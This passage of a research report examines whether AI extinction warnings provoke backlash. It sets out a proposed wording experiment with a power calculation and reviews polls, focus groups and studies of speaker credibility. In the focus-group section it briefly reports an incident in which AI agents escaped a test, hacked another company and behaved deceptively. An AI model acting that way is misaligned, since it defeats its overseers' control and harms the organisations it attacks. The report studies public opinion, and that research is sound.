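| **Request** | "You can weigh this evidence for yourself. You could write to your representative." | "There is no excuse for doubting this evidence. You could write to your representative." |
| **Order** | "You can weigh this evidence for yourself. You must write to your representative." | "There is no excuse for doubting this evidence. You must write to your representative." |

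Every version makes the same claim and proposes the same action. If orders provoke people, letters to representatives should drop most, and if closing the debate provokes them, belief in the danger should drop most. A version that does both would show whether two kinds of pressure do more damage than one.

A week before the reading, everyone would complete what looks like a general survey, with questions about trait reactance and several risks, including AI. After reading, they would rate their concern about AI from 1 to 7 and estimate the chance of extinction. They could then send a real letter. Finally, they would say whether the text had tried to pressure or manipulate them, how angry it made them and how much they trusted the writer. These questions would come last because asking about manipulation earlier could put the idea into their heads. The lighthouse group would answer the same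 questions about its own article, to show how much irritation any reading task causes.

A month later, a survey under a different name would ask about AI again, among other subjects. This would show whether the effect lasted, and people would have less reason to connect the question with the warning.

The sample has to be large enough to find a boomerang among the people most likely to show one. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points on the seven-point scale among the quarter of participants highest in trait reactance. Answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and those from the week before have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. Taking the earlier answers into account removes about half of the random variation, so each group needs

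2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² × (1 − 0.7²) / 0.2² ≈ 450

people high in trait reactance. That means 1,800 people in each group and 9,000 in total. If a fifth of them skipped the final survey, it could still detect a difference of about 0.22 points.

With 9,000 people, the experiment would have more than enough power to measure the average loss from forceful wording. The pooled health studies suggest that this loss is about 0.12 points, and comparing the two groups that received an order with the two that received a request could detect a difference as small as 0.07.

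Such an experiment is affordable. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each, in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. At that price, recruiting 9,000 people would cost about $74,000, plus payment for the two additional surveys.

The researcher should also run the four versions as online advertisements that people are free to ignore, and record how many people click, hide or report them. If orders attract more clicks but reduce belief among high-reactance readers in the main experiment, campaigners who judge warnings by clicks would choose the most harmful version.

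## How much of the public suspects exaggeration

About a quarter of American adults think AI leaders warn of human extinction as a form of marketing, and roughly twice as many think the leaders are sincere. Polls can show how common suspicion is and whether the public has become less worried as the warnings have multiplied. Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether the warnings make people feel pressured, so polls can't show how common reactance is.

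### Sincerity and marketing

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, less than a week after the shock of Coxon's posts peaked. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so chose neither answer.

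Many more people took the danger seriously than suspected the warnings were marketing. In the same survey, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Landymore called the people who suspect marketing "a loud minority". The survey supports calling them a minority, but it didn't measure how vocal they are.

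People can suspect a speaker's motives without dismissing the danger. At least 4% of adults in the survey did so, since 26% suspected marketing and only 22% thought the risk very small or absent. The true share is probably larger, because some of those who dismissed the risk likely thought the leaders were sincere but mistaken.

People can also distrust AI leaders and still believe that they mean what they say. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. If both surveys represent the public well, at least 24% of adults distrust these leaders but think their extinction warnings are sincere. This combination is reasonable, because someone who thinks an executive is reckless may easily believe that the executive's product is dangerous.

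The 26% is a limited measure of how many people suspect hype. It concerns AI leaders, so it doesn't show how many people suspect Hinton, Yudkowsky or a researcher who has just resigned. A respondent who agreed with Serazio that a warning can be both alarm and advertising may have struggled to choose an answer. Without an earlier survey with the same wording, nobody can tell whether the September warnings increased or reduced suspicion.

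The survey is also a poor guide to which party is more suspicious. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain. Neither news report breaks down the 26% by party, and guessing would be unwise because the sales-pitch argument has prominent supporters on both the left and the right.

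### Whether AI in general is overhyped

An older and more widely quoted figure comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Thinking about everything they had heard or read about AI, 21% of Americans surveyed in June 2025 thought people had made it a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought people had made it a smaller deal, and 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Another 5% had heard nothing about AI.

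Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that she felt "a little saturated" with AI headlines and had thought the public might too. She took the low figure as a sign that people think there is something real behind the attention.

This question didn't mention danger. Respondents could have answered "a bigger deal than it really is" because they had heard too many promises about cures for cancer, or "a smaller deal" because they thought the benefits were underrated. The 21% therefore measures a general feeling that AI is overhyped, which is close to Bender and Hanna's view but doesn't single out extinction warnings. The difference between this figure and Politico's 26% also doesn't show that suspicion grew by five points in a year.

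In a more recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most American voters said that the Trump administration and Congress don't take the risks of AI seriously enough. People who thought the warnings were mostly exaggerated would be unlikely to say this, although some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or unemployment.

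Pollsters outside the United States don't seem to have asked whether people think extinction warnings are marketing. The closest evidence is from Britain and is about jobs. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Evidently most people will accept an alarming forecast that came from the head of an AI company. Job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, though, and people tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them.

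### Concern after the September warnings

Surveys taken in the weeks after Coxon's posts found widespread worry about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

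These are single readings, so a high level of concern after a warning doesn't show that concern rose. To measure a change, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words, as Quinnipiac did in March and late September. In the later survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That was little changed from March, even though the biggest public warnings so far and the hacking of Hugging Face came between the two surveys. But the question is only about daily life, and a person can expect a chatbot to help with homework this year and still fear what its successors might do.

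The polling firm YouGov has asked the most relevant question several times, which is how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The early results went down:

| When YouGov asked | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The first two figures come from YouGov's own reports (the second is in YouGov, 2023), and the third comes from MarketingProfs. The third figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 10-point fall was not just chance.

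This drop in concern may not be a reaction against warnings, although it coincided with them. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, and many famous scientists repeated the warning over the following year. But the first survey took place a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the technology was new and startling. By late 2024 millions of people had used a chatbot without coming to harm, which could have reassured them whatever the scientists were saying. In the 2024 survey, concern was also higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and who had presumably heard the most warnings. This is only weak evidence against a boomerang effect, because they may have read about AI out of existing worry.

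YouGov found that concern recovered between March and the middle of 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it had reached 61% among liberals by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives it was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023.

Asking people how concerned they are mixes how likely they think extinction is with how bad they think it would be, which affects all these figures. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be very concerned, because a 1% chance of everyone dying is large. Repeating the same wording helps, as long as people interpret it the same way each time.

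Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks a broader question, how Americans feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT's release explains this rise at least as well as any warning does. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey up to June 2026, through three more years of warnings.

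### What the averages rule out

Between 2023 and 2026, as catastrophe warnings became more frequent and prominent, concern about AI rose a great deal among liberals and stayed about level among conservatives. This is reasonable evidence against a large, general boomerang effect, which should have lowered concern unless something else pushed it up.

Rising public concern doesn't prove that the warnings didn't backfire, because many other things also pushed concern up. If the Hugging Face attack increased the share of worried people by 10 points and the warnings reduced it by 3, pollsters would record a rise of 7 points even though the warnings had backfired. A rising average shows only that any damage from the warnings was smaller than the combined effect of everything else.

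For the same reason, campaigners can't take credit for the rise. Americans were turning against AI well before September 2026:

- **Jobs:** The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).
- **Overall harm:** After two years of improving attitudes, Americans cooled towards AI in the survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University. Semafor reported that nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.
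- **Data centres:** Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and early summer 2026, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Someone who objects to a data centre because of their electricity bill may become more willing to believe other bad news about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during a week with a series of warnings, but Britons had also read about the same hacking incidents as Americans.

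Belief in the worst outcome was also common a year before Coxon's posts. In October 2025, Android Central (2025) reported a YouGov survey for Yahoo under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of Americans expected both. The two beliefs are compatible, since a machine less intelligent than people could start a nuclear war, but it seems more likely that many people hadn't thought much about either question. If so, their opinions could change quickly in either direction.

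### What the averages can hide

A steady average can hide people changing their minds in opposite directions. If the number of worried people in a group of 100 conservatives fell from 45 to 44, one person may have stopped worrying, or 16 may have stopped while 15 others started. YouGov surveys different people each time, so we can't tell from its results which happened.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned mostly the same people twice, in February–March and in June–July 2026, which gives an idea of how much individuals move. The share who thought AI would be bad for the United States was 42% the first time and 39% or 40% the second, a difference that could easily be chance. But the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.64. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2, this means that individual changes had a standard deviation of about

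1.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.64)) ≈ 1.0 point.

We would see that much movement if, for example, 40% of people changed their answer by one point and 16% by two, with rises and falls cancelling out. Some of this movement is carelessness, or people hovering between two answers. But it could easily hide a minority whom the warnings had put off. The second survey finished seven weeks before Coxon's posts, so it can't show their effect.

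The national average conceals changes within the political parties. Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The national figure barely changed as the parties converged, so concern must have fallen among Republicans while it rose among Democrats.

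The Republicans' fall could be a boomerang effect, but their party's leader had also changed his government's policy on AI and was promoting the technology, and many voters follow leaders they like. The AP-NORC poll from October 2026 also fits the explanation that voters followed their leader, since about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Columnists who use "doomer" as a party insult may also have contributed.

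The YouGov figures suggest that conservatives resisted the warnings but did not become less concerned in response. Their concern was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, though the estimate is rough. If around 350 conservatives took part in 2026, which is typical for a survey of 1,100 adults, the margin of error on their 44% would be about 5 points. In Coppock's experiments, Democrats and Republicans who read the same article changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. In the YouGov surveys, liberals' concern changed by 19 points while conservatives' stayed about the same. The most likely reason for the difference is that liberals and conservatives had been reading different articles.

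### Indifference

Some campaigners say the public rejects extinction warnings when they mean the public ignores them. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, helps distinguish the two. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

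Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and treated AI as a leading issue. About 93% of those who expected extinction gave priority to something else. Reactance is a bad explanation of their behaviour, because people restoring their freedom to hold an opinion would be expected to disagree with the warning, and these voters agreed with its main claim.

The headline's "don't care" overstates the finding, however. Voters could name only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, after the cost of living and health care, would count as indifferent. Others may care but feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, recalled *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People who feel helpless need a different remedy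 from those who are indifferent, such as a specific and believable action they can take.

Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for most voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. The Argument's survey took place about a month before the Hugging Face attack, so AI may have become a higher priority since.

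### Replacing the speakers with an incident

That attack became part of an accidental test of what makes catastrophe warnings believable. Engagious, a message-testing company, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in mid-August 2026. In these "dial tests", participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

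In the script for the July groups, the reason given to worry about catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full details of the Hugging Face attack became public before the August groups met, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack, in which AI agents escaped from a test, hacked another company and behaved deceptively.

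Engagious writes that participants no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering". Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

The groups can't show that conservatives distrusted the executives, because Engagious removed speakers with something to sell and added evidence at the same time. Listeners who suspected the speakers' motives should have responded to the first change, and listeners who doubted the claims should have responded to the second. Many conservatives also admired Musk, so hostility to the speakers' politics would be only a partial explanation. A third version that replaced the executives with a scientist who has no AI company, and didn't mention the incident, would have helped to separate the two causes.

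Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't persuaded users because they didn't feel any dumber, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. Either change, or news coverage between the two rounds, could have made listeners more receptive by the time they heard about catastrophe.

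The memo doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the scripts or include a control group that heard neither. It also makes its money by finding messages that work, so it has an interest in reporting that a rewrite succeeded. It compared its safety script with a "techno-optimistic" one that, by its own description, contained many weak arguments. The result could still be right, and it is a useful hint about what to test properly.

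Participants in July supported six specific policies, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In August, conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" after hearing about the dangers, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Solution aversion would predict this preference. It also means a campaign could win support for safety rules from people who still think the extinction warnings are far-fetched.

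### Experiments on a speaker's interest

Psychologists have tested the effect of a speaker's interests on belief more carefully than the focus groups could. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. All the students read the same speech, but the researchers told some that the candidate had a background in business or was addressing the company's supporters, and told others that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists.

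Students found the speech more persuasive when it went against what they expected from the speaker. An environmentalist criticising a polluter in front of other environmentalists has reasons to do so apart from the facts. When a businessman makes the same criticism, the most likely explanation is that the company really is polluting the river. The students were informally applying the reasoning in Bayes' rule.

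A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that people could be persuaded even by someone they had no reason to respect, provided he seemed to have nothing to gain. Students read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts. When he argued for stronger courts, which would have been bad for him, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

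A financial interest can also make people doubt good evidence. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trials and who had funded them. The odds of doctors being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Doctors trusted company-funded trials less whether the trials were rigorous or poor. If listeners treat AI executives the same way, better evidence will help but won't remove the distrust, and it would be wiser to have someone else present it.

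These experiments compared one speaker or sponsor with another. They show that a message is less persuasive when its source appears to have a vested interest, but they give no reason to expect a boomerang effect.

These findings are hard to apply to AI because, as Axios pointed out, a warning that helps an executive with investors may hurt with consumers. A listener who thinks of investors will see Amodei as the environmentalist, saying what suits him, while one who thinks of customers, or of a company asking governments to slow its own industry, will see him as the businessman who criticises a polluter. Days before Politico's survey, Amodei had called for slower AI development, with support from Altman and Musk, which may partly explain why so many respondents thought AI leaders were sincere. The proportion could be lower when the same leaders are announcing a new product.

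Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in 2020 that people distinguish between dishonest and biased sources, and find a source less credible if they think it is biased, even when they consider it honest. Some of the Americans who told Public First that AI leaders believe their own warnings may therefore still discount those warnings as the views of people who have spent years among like-minded colleagues.
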